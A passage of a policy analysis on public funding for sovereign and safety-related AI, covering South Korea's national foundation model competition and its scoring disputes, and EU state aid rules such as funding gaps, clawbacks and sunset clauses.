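Another measure is whether competitors adopt a safety method that the recipient has published. A rival that assigns its own engineers to the method probably thinks it is useful, and use by others is what justified the public money. But a rival may adopt a method because it makes models more capable, as one would expect from Ren and colleagues' work on safety benchmarks. Two friendly companies could also agree to adopt each other's methods. The ministry would have to ask what the adopters used the method for.

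Insurance premiums are the closest equivalent to an export price. An insurer that has to pay for accidents loses money if it believes a false safety claim, and officials can compare premiums across firms. Premiums could work for common accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad financial advice, because insurers can build up a record of payouts. They would work badly for catastrophes, because there are no past payouts and no insurer could pay for the worst cases.

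For sovereign AI, the obvious substitute for export requirements is sales to customers who could go elsewhere. A ministry that has to use the national cloud has as little choice as a Korean car buyer in 1975, so its contract is not evidence of quality. A purchase by a hospital or foreign government that could have chosen another service is better evidence. The funder could copy the Korean rule for new industries by guaranteeing some public purchases at first and requiring that each year a larger share of sales go to customers who have a choice. Exporting to countries that pay none of the subsidy would be the hardest test.

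Export sales show whether a service is good, but not whether the state controls it. A company that resells an American cloud under a local name might sell very well abroad. The funder would also have to cut the foreign connection without warning and let engineers from another country record what still worked. Together, the two tests would catch both resellers and independent services that work poorly, and they would be harder to fake than either test alone.

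The comparison with exports fails in several ways. Buyers of Korean ships suffered if the ships were bad, but most of the people an unsafe AI system would harm are not its customers, so sales would not reflect the harm to them. Faults in ships also became apparent within a few years, while an AI developer could neglect a serious risk for a decade before anything happened. Any measure used in place of exports will cover only part of the work, and teams may neglect the rest, as the schoolteachers did in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example.

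Korea was also catching up. Its planners could look at Japan and see roughly which industries came next and what a competent steel mill produced. A country that wants to run and adapt existing AI models could likewise look at what others have done and set fairly exact targets. Nobody can do this for research on controlling systems more capable than any built so far, so the funder would have to invent the targets as well as check the results.

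A more basic difference is that Korean support was meant to become unnecessary. Once a shipyard had learned to build ships at the world price, it would keep exporting without help, so the government could phase out subsidies on a schedule. Some sovereign AI services might also become self-supporting, but practice will not make safety research profitable when its benefits go mostly to other people. That research will continue only as long as the state pays for it.

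Governments therefore have to withdraw support differently when they fund safety work. The Korean government could take away a shipyard's support, or its owner's shares, and still have a shipbuilding industry. A ministry that cancels the only grant for testing dangerous models punishes the recipient but also loses the tests. It can credibly threaten to cancel the grant only if another team is ready to take it over, which means funding more than one team from the start, as Korea has done in its competition for a national AI model.

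## Korea's competition for a national AI model

South Korea is testing whether a government today will withdraw support from companies that want to build sovereign AI. In June 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT began a competition to develop a national foundation model, a large general-purpose model that firms can adapt to their own uses. The ministry chose five teams, supplied them with AI chips and planned to drop teams in stages until two remained. *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026) reports that the target was at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models.

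LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage each led one of the five teams. Naver Cloud belongs to the country's main search company, and NC AI grew out of a game developer.

### The January cuts

In January 2026 the ministry cut two teams. NC AI's total score was too low. Naver Cloud had scored well enough to advance, but the ministry ruled that its model did not meet the requirement to be independently built. Naver had taken the trained image-processing part of its model from Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download. The ministry accepted that teams would borrow published designs, but it expected them to train the weights themselves.

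Naver's borrowed component posed little threat to continuity, because downloaded weights keep working after a supplier refuses service. The rule protects the ability to build the next model if no suitable foreign one is available. That ability may be worth paying for, but it is only one part of sovereignty. The teams still relied on foreign hardware, since the ministry supplied them with Nvidia chips.

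The ministry clarified the rule only after enforcing it. Its AI policy chief, Kim Kyung-man, said in August that critics of the first round had asked for a clearer standard of independence, and that the ministry had checked each model's compliance from the second round on. Companies deciding in 2025 whether to borrow a component would have wanted a clearer standard at the time.

The ministry then changed its rules again to make room for another team and chose Motif Technologies, a start-up. Critics called this unfair to the teams that had competed from the start. It is useful to be able to replace a failed recipient, but a funder should announce the procedure before it knows who has lost. Otherwise firms will suspect that it wrote the procedure for a particular company, and a firm that expects a second chance to enter has less to fear from failing.

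### The August round

The ministry judged the four remaining teams in August 2026 and cut Motif. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessments and 25 for user tests. The last column of the table comes from scores that the ministry released nine days after the cut.

| Part of the evaluation | Points available | Average of the four teams | Gap between first and last | Motif's score |
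|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 | 24.6, the highest |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 | 27.1, the lowest |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 | 14.1, the lowest |

SK Telecom scored 70.6 in total, Upstage 69.9, LG 69.0 and Motif 65.8. The user tests carried the fewest points but separated the teams most, so they influenced the ranking more than their weight suggests. A ministry that wants benchmarks to count for 40 percent of a decision has to consider how widely the scores will spread as well as the points available.

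The result looked odd because Motif 3, the start-up's model, had the highest score on the outside index that supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points. The ministry had commissioned Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models from around the world, to test all four models. Motif 3 scored 47, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. The ministry said this put Motif tenth in the world and ahead of every model from outside the United States and China.

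### Motif's objection

Motif at first accepted the decision, but nine days later it announced a formal objection. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif asked the ministry to publish the detailed scores, explain the experts' criteria and say whether users had known whose model they were testing. It did not ask to return to the competition. It also complained that the scoring formula had reduced its 16-point lead over LG on the outside index to about 4 points.

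Judging by the published figures, that seems to have happened because the ministry treated the index as a mark out of 100 and divided it by four, which turned Motif's 47 into just under 12 points and LG's 31 into just under 8. No team came near 100, so much of the 25-point range went unused. If the ministry had instead given the best of the four teams all 25 points and the others a proportional share, SK Telecom and Upstage would have finished at about 80, Motif at about 79 and LG at about 78, and LG would have been eliminated.

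Neither formula is obviously right. Dividing by four values a point of progress equally wherever a team stands, while the alternative rewards a team for beating its rivals. For the contest to be fair, the ministry had to choose the formula before it saw the scores, and it has a good defense on this point. Kim Kyung-man said that the ministry had agreed the criteria with the participating companies and published them on June 17, two months before the result, according to ZDNet Korea's *Ministry puts fairness and company protection first* (Nam, 2026; title translated, like those of the other Korean-language articles below). Rivals with opposed interests had all accepted the terms, which is better protection than a recipient's agreement to a test of its own.

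The question about blind testing is harder to dismiss. The ministry recruited a panel of 200 citizens to match the population by age and sex, and also counted the views of people who use AI at work. LG and SK Telecom are household names in Korea, unlike Motif. Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG overall, so losing a little more than 3 of the 25 user points to brand familiarity would have decided the outcome. Kim said that the ministry had asked evaluators to concentrate on the model and the prototype so that a polished interface would not sway them. That instruction doesn't address the influence of well-known names, which the ministry could have removed at almost no cost.

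The ministry also argued that it wanted models people and companies would use, not just models that performed well, so it had raised the points for usability in the expert assessment from 10 to 15. This is a legitimate aim, but "usability" gives experts a lot of discretion. The ministry at first published only averages and gaps, saying that full scores might stigmatize the losers, but released the full scores on August 27. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in ZDNet Korea's *Now it is Motif's turn to answer*, quote an employee of a rival team who welcomed the release but said nobody could tell how the ministry had picked the experts or what they had marked.

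Other rivals pointed out that Motif kept changing its complaint, and that AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data for improving models' weak points, had described itself as Motif 3's only data partner. They suggested that Motif might have trained its model to score well on the index, and challenged it to publish its scores from before the partnership. Motif replied that the work was meant to make its model better at carrying out tasks, not only to raise a benchmark score. The rivals stood to gain from the accusation and offered no test results to support it. Still, a funder may not want to rely on one public index, even if an independent firm runs it, because companies could train their models to score well on it.

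On September 10 the agency that administers the program told Motif that it had dismissed the objection. According to Kim (2026), in ZDNet Korea's *Motif's objection dismissed*, the notice gave no reasons, and the ministry said it would explain them separately. The decision may well have been correct, but without an explanation the next team to lose has little reason to accept its result, and the remaining teams don't know which parts of the judgment will apply to them.

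### Ranking teams and meeting a target

A competition that drops the lowest team always eliminates one team and advances the rest, however good or bad their models are. The ministry could have cut Motif even if all four models had reached 95 percent of the leaders' performance, and it could have advanced the other three even if none had come close. By contrast, Korean officials in the 1960s set export targets that a firm could miss even if every other firm did worse.

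With a ranking, the ministry doesn't need to know how hard the work is, and a chip shortage that slows every team equally does not change the order. However, a ranking doesn't show when to stop funding teams. After the August round, the ministry raised its chip support from around 768 of Nvidia's B200 processors to about 1,000, for teams whose models all trailed Motif's on the outside index. The 95 percent target could have shown when to stop, and because it rises as the leaders improve, the ministry would not have needed to rewrite the criteria.

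The ministry changed its tests for the second round. It had said from the start that the project had a "moving target" and that it would adjust goals and tests as technology changed. In the second round it put more weight on usability, formally checked independence and used the latest version of the outside index, which tests more of what recent models do, such as coding and using tools. Seo (2026) notes in iNews24's *Latecomer Motif leads global benchmark* that LG led the first round's benchmarks with 33.6 points out of 40 but came last of the four on the outside index in the second.

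Some revision of the criteria was sensible, since a test that suited the models of mid-2025 would have measured little a year later. But the third round began in September 2026, and officials were still discussing its criteria with the three teams in early October. ZDNet Korea's interview with the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, reports a plan to have the companies confirm in writing that they understand the final version. Written confirmation would make later complaints harder to sustain, but a team would still have lost the weeks it spent preparing for a different test.

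One academic interviewed for iNews24's *How to run the third evaluation* (Seo, 2026) proposed that an outside index should either set a pass mark or count for only 20 to 30 percent, because with more weight the national budget would end up serving a foreign leaderboard. The index already counted for 25 percent in August. The same academic wanted usability measured by reproducible figures, such as response time, running cost and results in trials by industry and government. These would be harder to dispute than an expert's impression, and companies would know in advance what they had to improve.

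### Whether safety counted

The ministry scored safety, but safety had little effect on the result. The other 15 benchmark points came from a test by the National Information Society Agency, a public body, which covered the Korean language, safety and reliability. The published breakdown has no separate line for safety, so its share of those 15 points is unknown. Motif scored lowest on this test, with 12.7, and the published averages imply that the other three teams averaged about 13, so the test hardly separated them. The outside index combines nine tests of skills such as coding, scientific reasoning and handling long documents. The test in it that comes closest to measuring safety checks whether a model invents facts.

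The experts may have considered safety too, since the ministry said LG's model had earned high marks for reliability and risk management. But their highest and lowest scores differed by only 2.4 points.

Independence was a requirement that performance could not offset, so Naver Cloud was eliminated even though it had enough points to advance. A model that was poor at refusing dangerous requests, however, could have made up the lost points with better coding or a more popular chatbot. If a government justifies a model partly on grounds of safety, it should set a minimum safety score alongside the independence rule. Korea's experience so far suggests that a ministry will enforce such a condition even against one of the country's largest technology companies.

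### Other support for the losers

The eliminated companies still receive some public support. Nam (2026), in ZDNet Korea's *After the national model project*, reports that Naver Cloud won a place in a government program for security-focused AI and is supplying models for a defense ministry command system. NC AI leads a government project worth 49.4 billion won on AI that carries out tasks by itself. Motif belongs to a consortium in a program that offers AI services to the whole population. Kim Kyung-man said that elimination should not count against a company elsewhere.

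That is a more lenient policy than Korea's in the 1960s, when a firm that made no effort to export risked losing government favors across its business. It may also be fairer. A team that cannot build the best general model might still be the best supplier of a command system, and the public would lose if the ministry blacklisted it. But a second program could become a way to compensate companies that were cut. The awards alone don't show whether this happened in Korea. An official could check how many companies bid for each project, who judged them, and whether the eligibility rules changed after the cuts.

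### A larger program beside the first

By late August the minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, was publicly asking whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier still made sense when AI changed every three to six months. Ryu Je-myung later said the ministry's doubts began in April, when Anthropic released a preview of its Mythos model. Over the next two months, companies and experts told officials that the existing project was too small to keep up. In September there were reports that the ministry might cancel the final round. In October the ministry said it would choose two finalists in February 2027, as planned, and continue supporting them into a fourth stage.

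The government also plans a separate program for frontier AI, meaning models near the limit of what anyone can build. Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* that the government's share is 4.7 trillion won, or about $3.5 billion, and that work is due to start in March 2027. Bae justified the program by citing cybersecurity threats and unsolved problems facing humanity. According to Seo (2026), in iNews24's *Ministry to spend 9.4 trillion won on AI*, the September budget proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips and 800 billion won for training data. These two items total 4.65 trillion won, close to the planned 4.7 trillion.

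The frontier program changes how much a company loses if it is eliminated from the existing competition. Suppose that continued support from the existing competition is worth 10 to a company, a frontier award is worth 100, and every applicant has a 20 percent chance of winning the award. A team eliminated in February loses 10 and keeps its chance at the award. If the two finalists got a preference that raised their chance to 30 percent and lowered everyone else's to 15 percent, an eliminated team would lose 10 + 30 − 15 = 25. The preference would give teams more to lose in the existing competition, but it would also sometimes give the larger award to a finalist when an outsider was better.

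Ryu described the same conflict. The vice minister said the finalists could reasonably expect some advantage, but consideration for them should not distort how the government allocates money. The ministry first considered giving the frontier work directly to the two finalists. Bae told the National Assembly on October 23 that it had dropped this idea because each would have received more than 10,000 chips, about ten times as many as before, which might have looked like favoritism. *Frontier AI was not the president's order* (Seo, 2026, iNews24) reports that the ministry now plans an open call and will buy a stake instead of giving a grant. An open call is the better choice if the old project's results count only as evidence of ability. Motif and Naver Cloud could then compete on their models.

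The opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the whole program at 16 trillion won, 11 trillion of it from private investors, and said that it could give one group a monopoly and press companies into contributing. Newspim's *Four trillion won on a three-page paper* (Song, 2026) also reports Park's suspicion that the program might create jobs for the government's allies. The ministry had not yet chosen any recipient, so Park could not point to a favored company, and the claim remains a suspicion. Some of the complaints about missing paperwork are legitimate, though. Bae, who says that the program was the minister's own proposal, admitted that some of the meetings that shaped it left no minutes. Lawmakers could read the draft budget only by inspecting it, because the finance authorities objected to releasing it. Critics and ministers alike would need these records to show later whether a company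 had steered the program.

Whether the funding is justified depends on what it would buy. Ryu called it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and said the program could aim for a model close to China's best open ones. But anyone can already download those models and run them on servers in Seoul. Korea would be paying for weights that it had trained itself and could trust not to contain hidden faults, for a workforce that could train the next version, and for protection in case Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs. The ministry could put a price on each of these benefits, but they are much smaller than the benefit of a model to a country that would otherwise have none.

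The cybersecurity argument needs the same scrutiny. The ministry's budget also includes models and services built for security, and tools to detect and stop attacks by AI. An official would have to ask what a general model that matches China's best open models adds to them. Defenders may need a model as capable as the attackers', and matching the Chinese models might not be enough for that. If they mainly need to find and fix flaws in Korean software, a specialized tool could do it for less.

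Experts also doubt that Korea needs two programs. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model once it exists, which would leave the two finalists of the older competition with few customers. Bae answers that many uses call for a cheaper, faster or more specialized model. That is plausible, but the ministry announced a different purpose in 2025, when it asked five teams to come within 5 percent of the world's best models. For the purpose Bae describes, the right test in the February round would be cost and performance in particular industries.

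On December 2 the National Assembly passed the 2027 budget. Money for the frontier program was to come from a new fund that invests extra tax revenue from the chip industry. Legislators cut the fund's planned spending from 45.4 trillion won to 39 trillion, according to iNews24's *825 trillion won budget passed on time* (Cho, 2026). They also reduced the share of its spending that the government can change without their approval from 30 percent to 20. The next day the ministry's AI budget was still 9.4 trillion won, as in September, which suggests that the frontier program survived mostly intact.

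Kim (2026) reports in ZDNet Korea's *Government pours 9.4 trillion won into AI* that companies and academics responded by asking the government to buy Korean AI as well. They argue that the spending will not make Korean firms grow unless the state creates the first demand. Early orders could help a good model find its first users, but they would be evidence of quality only if the departments placing them were free to choose a foreign model.

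## Ending and recovering support in European programs

Korea's ministry could cut Naver Cloud and Motif fairly easily because other teams carried on without them. A government that has paid one company to build one plant has less freedom. If the plant disappoints, the government must either pay more or close a plant that a town depends on. European governments have faced this choice many times, and EU rules are meant to limit their payments, end them on a set date and recover some of the money.

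### Why threats to stop paying are weak

The Hungarian economist János Kornai noticed that state-owned firms in socialist economies could make losses indefinitely without shutting down, which he called a soft budget constraint. In an appreciation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), the economist Gérard Roland writes that, as a result, firms kept asking for more resources, hardly responded to prices, and caused shortages throughout the economy.

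Maskin (1996) mentions ideology as one possible reason, since socialist governments were committed to full employment, but adds that Western economies can have the problem too. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) shows that it can arise even when a funder cares only about money. Suppose two firms each ask for 100. The sound project returns 130. The poor one returns nothing unless the funder adds another 100, after which it returns 150. No funder would knowingly choose the poor project, which costs 200 in total, but the funder cannot tell the two apart at the start. By the time the poor project needs more money, the first 100 is already spent, and another 100 will bring in 150, so the funder pays. The firm with the poor project applies because it expects this.

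A ministry is in a weaker position than that funder. If a second payment of 100 would return only 80, a bank would stop, because it would lose 20. But a ministry will continue if closing the plant would mean a loss of 30 in unemployment benefits and embarrassment.

Dewatripont and Maskin found that a threat to refuse further funding is more believable when credit is spread among many lenders, a protection that a country with a single AI fund lacks. In their model, a project that needs more money has to get it from a new lender. The first lender then has less reason to supervise the project, because the new lender would share the benefit, and weaker supervision lowers the project's value. If its expected return falls from 150 to 90, nobody will lend the second 100, and firms with poor projects stop applying.

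Rapid progress in AI also makes it easy for companies to keep asking for more money. A company whose national model has fallen behind can argue that one more training run would close the gap. By the time the run ends, the leading models have improved, and the company can make the same argument again.

### Ending support by default

A sunset clause ends a subsidy on a fixed date unless the recipients and their allies persuade the government to renew it. Without one, payments continue until opponents persuade the government to stop them, over the objections of recipients who have far more at stake than any single taxpayer.

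*Industrial Policy for the Twenty-First Century* (Rodrik, 2004) includes an automatic sunset clause among its ten design principles. Another principle requires clear criteria for success and failure for every project, because without them recipients can keep collecting support despite poor results, and officials can claim success to protect their programs. Rodrik would ideally judge success by productivity instead of jobs or output. This matters for the soft budget constraint, because a plant that employs many people will pass a jobs test even if it should close.

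Rodrik also expects some funded projects to fail and thinks a government that never makes mistakes is not trying hard enough. The aim should be to make failures cheap, and an end date does this by limiting how long a failing project is funded.

Rodrik's own comparison of six export subsidy programs complicates the case for automatic rules. The programs with the clearest rules and the least room for manipulation were not the most effective. The best ones were in places such as Brazil and South Korea, where officials worked closely with the exporters they subsidized. Governments can reconcile this finding with automatic rules by fixing the end date and letting officials keep their discretion until then.

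However, renewal can become a formality. A subsidy of 10 a year forever is worth 100 to a firm that discounts the future at 10 percent a year. The same subsidy for five years is worth about 38, so firms have less reason to lobby for it. But if everyone expects renewal, the subsidy is still worth 100, and the end date only adds a new round of lobbying every five years. Firms will take an end date seriously only if they have seen support lapse.

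### How the EU tests a subsidy in advance

The EU treaties generally bar governments from giving firms subsidies that distort competition between member states, and the European Commission decides on exceptions. The rules are mainly meant to stop countries from outbidding one another, but they also make a government's refusal more credible, since a minister under pressure to rescue a company can say that the Commission has to agree.

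The exceptions include cross-border ventures called Important Projects of Common European Interest (IPCEIs). Schmitz (2025) counts ten, with €37.2 billion in state aid. The current rules are in the European Commission's *Criteria for the analysis of the compatibility with the internal market* (2021).

The Commission begins with the incentive effect, its name for additionality. Aid must not pay for costs that a company "would anyhow incur" or cover normal business risk. The company has to apply before it starts building or places its first firm order for equipment, so an AI company that had already ordered its chips would be too late. The government then has to state what the aid will change, such as whether the project will happen at all or only be bigger or faster, and describe what the company would do without it. The Commission invites governments to support this with the company's internal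 documents, such as board presentations, which are useful for the same reason as statements to investors.

The next step is to calculate the funding gap, which is the amount by which a project falls short of the return that the firm needs. Suppose a data center costs €1,000 million today and will bring in €330 million after one year and €605 million after two, when it closes. The firm needs a return of 10 percent a year, so future money counts for less:

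330 / 1.10 + 605 / 1.10² = 300 + 500 = 800

funding gap = 1,000 − 800 = €200 million

The state may pay up to €200 million, as long as this does not exceed the costs the rules allow. If the firm has a real alternative project, the Commission compares the two projects instead. A firm that could earn €50 million in today's money from the alternative would need €250 million to choose this one.

Small changes in the firm's assumptions have a large effect on the permitted aid. If the firm forecasts 10 percent less income, the present value falls to 720 and the gap rises to 280, so the permitted aid rises by 40 percent. If it persuades officials that it needs a return of 15 percent instead of 10, the gap rises to about 256. The firm knows much more than the Commission about both figures. Forecasting is even harder for AI because nobody can say with confidence what an hour of computing will sell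 for in three years.

The Commission applied the tests to the first microelectronics IPCEI and approved it in December 2018. Four governments had proposed the project, which involved 27 companies and a total cost of more than €7.8 billion. According to Lexxion's *An Important (and so far, Unique) Project of Common European Interest*, some companies had told their governments that they might move activities outside the EU, partly because of offers they had allegedly received there. The Commission found no proper evidence that any company had seriously considered a defined alternative when it applied. It nevertheless assumed that there would be no project without aid, and went on to assess the funding gaps.

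For several companies, the aid covered less than half of the funding gap, yet they were still willing to go ahead. The governments attributed this to long-term strategic benefits that the calculation left out. That may be true, but a firm that accepts half of what it supposedly needs did not need the full amount and may have needed nothing. Lexxion also points out that the foreign offers, if real, should have capped the aid, because a government never has to exceed an offer to match it.

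The 2021 rules call for better evidence, but they let the Commission consider aid that competitors outside the EU have received. A European AI company can nearly always point to such a competitor.

### Clawbacks

A clawback requires a recipient to repay support after failure, breach or unexpectedly high profit. In IPCEIs the term usually refers to profit. When the European Commission approved the first hydrogen IPCEI, it stated that large ventures that proved very successful would return part of the aid (*Commission approves up to 5.4 billion euro of public support*, 2022).

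*Clawback-Mechanism for the IPCEI Hydrogen* (2022), from the Dutch enterprise agency RVO, sets out draft terms for later hydrogen projects. They apply to recipients of more than €50 million in one country. Each recipient keeps separate project accounts, which an independent auditor approves every year. Starting two years after the subsidized phase ends, officials add up the project's actual cash flows, including the aid, and adjust them for the return the firm needed. If the total is positive, there is a surplus to share.

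The draft contains two ways of sharing it. Under one, the state takes 60 percent. Under the other, which follows the first hydrogen project, it takes the smaller of 60 percent and the share of eligible costs that the aid covered. The firm never repays more than the aid plus interest. For the data center above, with €200 million in aid and all costs eligible, the results in millions of today's euros would be:

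| Actual earnings | Surplus after aid | Repaid at 60% | Repaid at the aid's 20% share of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800, as forecast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 40 |
| 1,300 | 500 | The aid plus interest | 100 |

The clawback deliberately leaves part of the surplus with the firm, because a firm that had to hand over every extra euro would have no reason to earn it. As a result, it reduces the gain from understating expected profits but does not remove it. Suppose a firm expects earnings of 800, forecasts 720 and receives 280. If it earns 800, the surplus is 80. At 60 percent, it repays 48 and keeps 32 that it should not have received. Under the other formula, the state's share is 28 percent, so the firm keeps about 58.

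A firm could also hide the surplus, for example by selling hydrogen cheaply to its parent company. Under the draft, the market price replaces the recorded price if the two are far apart and the firm cannot justify the difference. An AI fund would need the same rule for computing time, since many data center owners are their own biggest customers.

There appears to be no public report of a company repaying money under an IPCEI clawback. One reason is that the first tests fall in 2027 under the main version of the draft terms. Another is that few hydrogen projects look likely to make a surplus, as about two-thirds have been abandoned, delayed or heavily changed. Repayments could also go unnoticed, because governments must publish every award above €100,000 but are not required to publish repayments.

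Evidence on the incentive effect is also thin after the award. The German taxpayers' institute DSi found in *IPCEI-Subventionen* that nobody had recorded how much private investment the aid had triggered. When DSi asked the economics ministry, the ministry referred it to the individual companies.

### When a funded project fails

Two German battery projects show why it is much easier to withhold money than to recover it. ACC, a joint venture of Stellantis, Mercedes-Benz and TotalEnergies, planned a battery cell factory in Kaiserslautern that would have created up to 2,000 jobs. The federal and state governments approved €436.8 million for it in 2021. ACC paused the project in spring 2024.

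The Bundesregierung's *Hochlauf der Produktion von Batteriezellen als Schlüsseltechnologie* (2026), a reply by the German federal government to members of parliament, reports that ACC had received €2.75 million, or 0.7 percent, of the €385.7 million in federal money. The amount was small because payment depended on milestones. A trade union leader argued publicly that no site in Germany was better suited to making battery cells, and officials attended a round table with the state's premier. But the government had hardly any past spending of its own to defend, and it paid nothing after the pause.

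Cellforce, a Porsche subsidiary, had received €32.6 million in federal money and €14 million from the state of Baden-Württemberg before Porsche gave up on mass production in 2025. About 200 of Cellforce's 286 employees lost their jobs. The grant came with targets for employment, production capacity and cell performance, and Cellforce had to comply with its conditions for five years after the funding period.

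The Bundesregierung's *Mögliche Rückforderung von Fördermitteln im Zusammenhang mit der Schließung der Batteriezellfertigung* (2026) explains why terms like these did not make repayment automatic. The ministry revoked the grant only from August 25, 2025, the day work stopped. Cellforce argued that it had used the money as intended until then. In February 2026 the ministry was still waiting to check the company's spending accounts before deciding whether to reclaim any earlier payments.

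Cellforce may well be right. If a state reclaims everything from a company that tried honestly and failed, its grant becomes a loan, and companies will refuse to do risky work on those terms. But if the state reclaims nothing, a rent-seeker keeps all the money it received before it quit. Paying by milestone avoids much of this dispute because the state can stop paying, and honest teams keep the money for the stages they completed.

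Recovery can take far longer if a government is reluctant to pursue it. The Commission ordered Bulgaria to recover illegal aid it had given through forest land swaps. Chambers' *Bulgaria's Forest Land Swaps* describes how the Commission later sued Bulgaria for failing to recover the aid. The EU's Court of Justice decided the case in November 2025, more than ten years after the order.

A company that has not complied with an order to repay illegal aid cannot receive IPCEI support. This is a simpler sanction for firms that want more money, because a ministry can enforce it without suing anyone. For an AI developer that applies to several programs at once, losing access to all of them could matter more than repaying one grant.

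### How time limits held up

The strictest time limit in EU state aid applies to companies in danger of failing. They can get rescue aid, normally a loan or guarantee for up to six months, and then restructuring aid if they have a credible plan to recover. After that, they can get neither for ten years, except in exceptional and unforeseeable circumstances that they did not cause. This principle, which officials call "one time, last time", is aimed at Kornai's problem, since a firm that knows it can be rescued only once has a strong reason to use the time well.

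In 2017 Italy lent the airline Alitalia €900 million as it entered insolvency proceedings, and the loans remained unpaid long past their due date. In September 2021 the Commission ruled that they were illegal aid and that Italy had to recover them. Alitalia stopped flying the next month. The Commission decided that ITA Airways, the new state-owned airline that took over part of the business, was not liable for the debt. State aid control helped to end a company that Italian governments had supported for decades, but taxpayers were left with a claim against the insolvent airline. An AI fund could lose money in the same way if a failing developer's staff and models moved to a new company that was not liable for its debts.

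Emergency rules have been more flexible. In March 2020 the Commission adopted a temporary framework that let governments support firms through the pandemic until the end of that year, then extended it several times. Governments met little resistance to how they applied it. Derenne and Jouve knew of no national court case in 2020–2022 alleging unlawful aid in carrying out a COVID measure, although the airline Ryanair challenged many of the Commission's approvals before the EU courts.

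| Framework | Start | First planned end | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | March 2020 | December 2020 | Extended until June 2022, with some investment support lasting longer |
| Crisis, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine | March 2022 | December 2022 | Replaced in October 2022 and again in March 2023 |
| Crisis and transition | March 2023 | December 2023 for crisis aid, December 2025 for clean industry | Crisis aid mostly ended in June 2024; the rest was replaced early |
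| Clean Industrial Deal | June 2025 | December 2030 | In force |

By June 2025 the Commission had approved more than €85 billion under the clean industry parts of the third framework. It then used the experience to argue for a stable, long-term replacement. The Commission's *Framework for State Aid measures to support the Clean Industrial Deal* (2025) justifies extra support for clean technology factories partly by Europe's need for resilience, and AI companies make the same kind of argument about sovereignty.

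The end dates had some meaning, since general pandemic support did end, though 18 months late, and so did most of the aid for high energy prices. In both cases the emergency had passed and most firms could manage without help. Support for factories continued because the firms that would build them still wanted it and governments still had a reason to give it. The Commission could also extend or replace a framework without a vote in the European Parliament, so the sunset clauses put the burden of proof on the institution that had written the rules.

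One small provision in the IPCEI rules worked better. The rules bar companies in financial difficulty, but they made an exception for those that got into difficulty after the start of 2020, for as long as the pandemic framework applied. The exception therefore expired with the framework, and no one had to decide on it separately. An AI fund that grants an emergency exemption, for example from competitive bidding, could tie it to the emergency in the same way.

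### Airbus

Airbus is the hardest case for the view that support must end to be worthwhile. From the 1970s, France, Germany, Britain and Spain lent it money to develop aircraft. Airbus repaid each loan through a charge on every plane it sold, so the governments lost part of their money if a model sold badly and could earn more than they had lent if it sold very well.

Defenders of the repayable government funding for Airbus consider it a success. When Airbus began, American companies dominated the market for large passenger jets, and a newcomer had to spend billions before its first sale. Private lenders would probably not have taken that risk. The A320 became one of the best-selling aircraft ever, and airlines everywhere gained from having a second strong supplier. Because repayment depended on sales, the governments also shared in the result and did not have to predict how profitable each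 model would be.

Critics of Airbus, led by Boeing and the American government, say the subsidy never ended. Governments lent Airbus money for the A350 even after it overtook Boeing in annual deliveries in 2003. They also lent money for the A380, which sold so poorly that Airbus stopped making it in 2021, with part of the loans unpaid. The World Trade Organization ruled that the loans were subsidies that had harmed Boeing, and in 2019 it allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European imports a year. It also found that Boeing had received illegal subsidies. In 2021 the two sides suspended their tariffs for five years.

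A loan can contain a subsidy even when the borrower repays it in full. Suppose a private lender would have charged 12 percent a year for a risky project and the government charges 6. On a loan of 100 repaid after ten years, the government collects 179, while the private lender would have collected 311. Critics can truthfully object to the 132 difference even though defenders are right that the loan was repaid with interest.

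The trade dispute also produced evidence that the loans to Airbus were additional, which a finance ministry defending them would want to prove. To show harm to Boeing, the United States had to argue that Airbus could not have launched its aircraft when it did without the loans, and the WTO largely agreed. This evidence is stronger than an applicant's word because it came from an opponent of the loans.

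Both readings seem right for different periods. The early loans created a competitor, which is hard to do any other way. By the time of the A350, Airbus was a large, established company, and it should have had to show why it still could not borrow on ordinary terms. Each loan had its own repayment schedule, but nothing in the arrangement ended Airbus's access to new loans once it had caught up. A country that lends to a national AI developer could avoid this by stating in the first contract that it will make no new loans on special terms after the developer reaches, say, a fifth of its home market or two years of profit.

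### What the EU's auditors found

In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, reported on the EU's investment in AI. In 2018 the Commission had set targets of €20 billion in public and private investment over the years 2018–2020 and €20 billion a year in the following decade. The auditors found that these targets were vague, had not changed since, and left unclear how much each member state should contribute. The Commission had increased EU spending on AI research, but had not brought in much more private co-financing. The gap between American and European investment in AI had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion.

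An official cannot use a target that mixes public and private money across all member states to decide which program to stop. The people running each program can blame the others if investment falls short and take credit if it rises.

In 2025 the European Court of Auditors examined the EU's microchip strategy, which aimed for 20 percent of the world market by 2030. The Commission's own forecast was that the EU's share would rise from 9.8 percent in 2022 to 11.7 percent in 2030. The Commission controlled only €4.5 billion, about 5 percent, of the €86 billion expected under the European Chips Act, while the largest manufacturers had budgeted €405 billion to invest between 2020 and 2023 alone. The auditors also warned that so much of the money was going to a few large companies that one canceled project could affect the whole sector.

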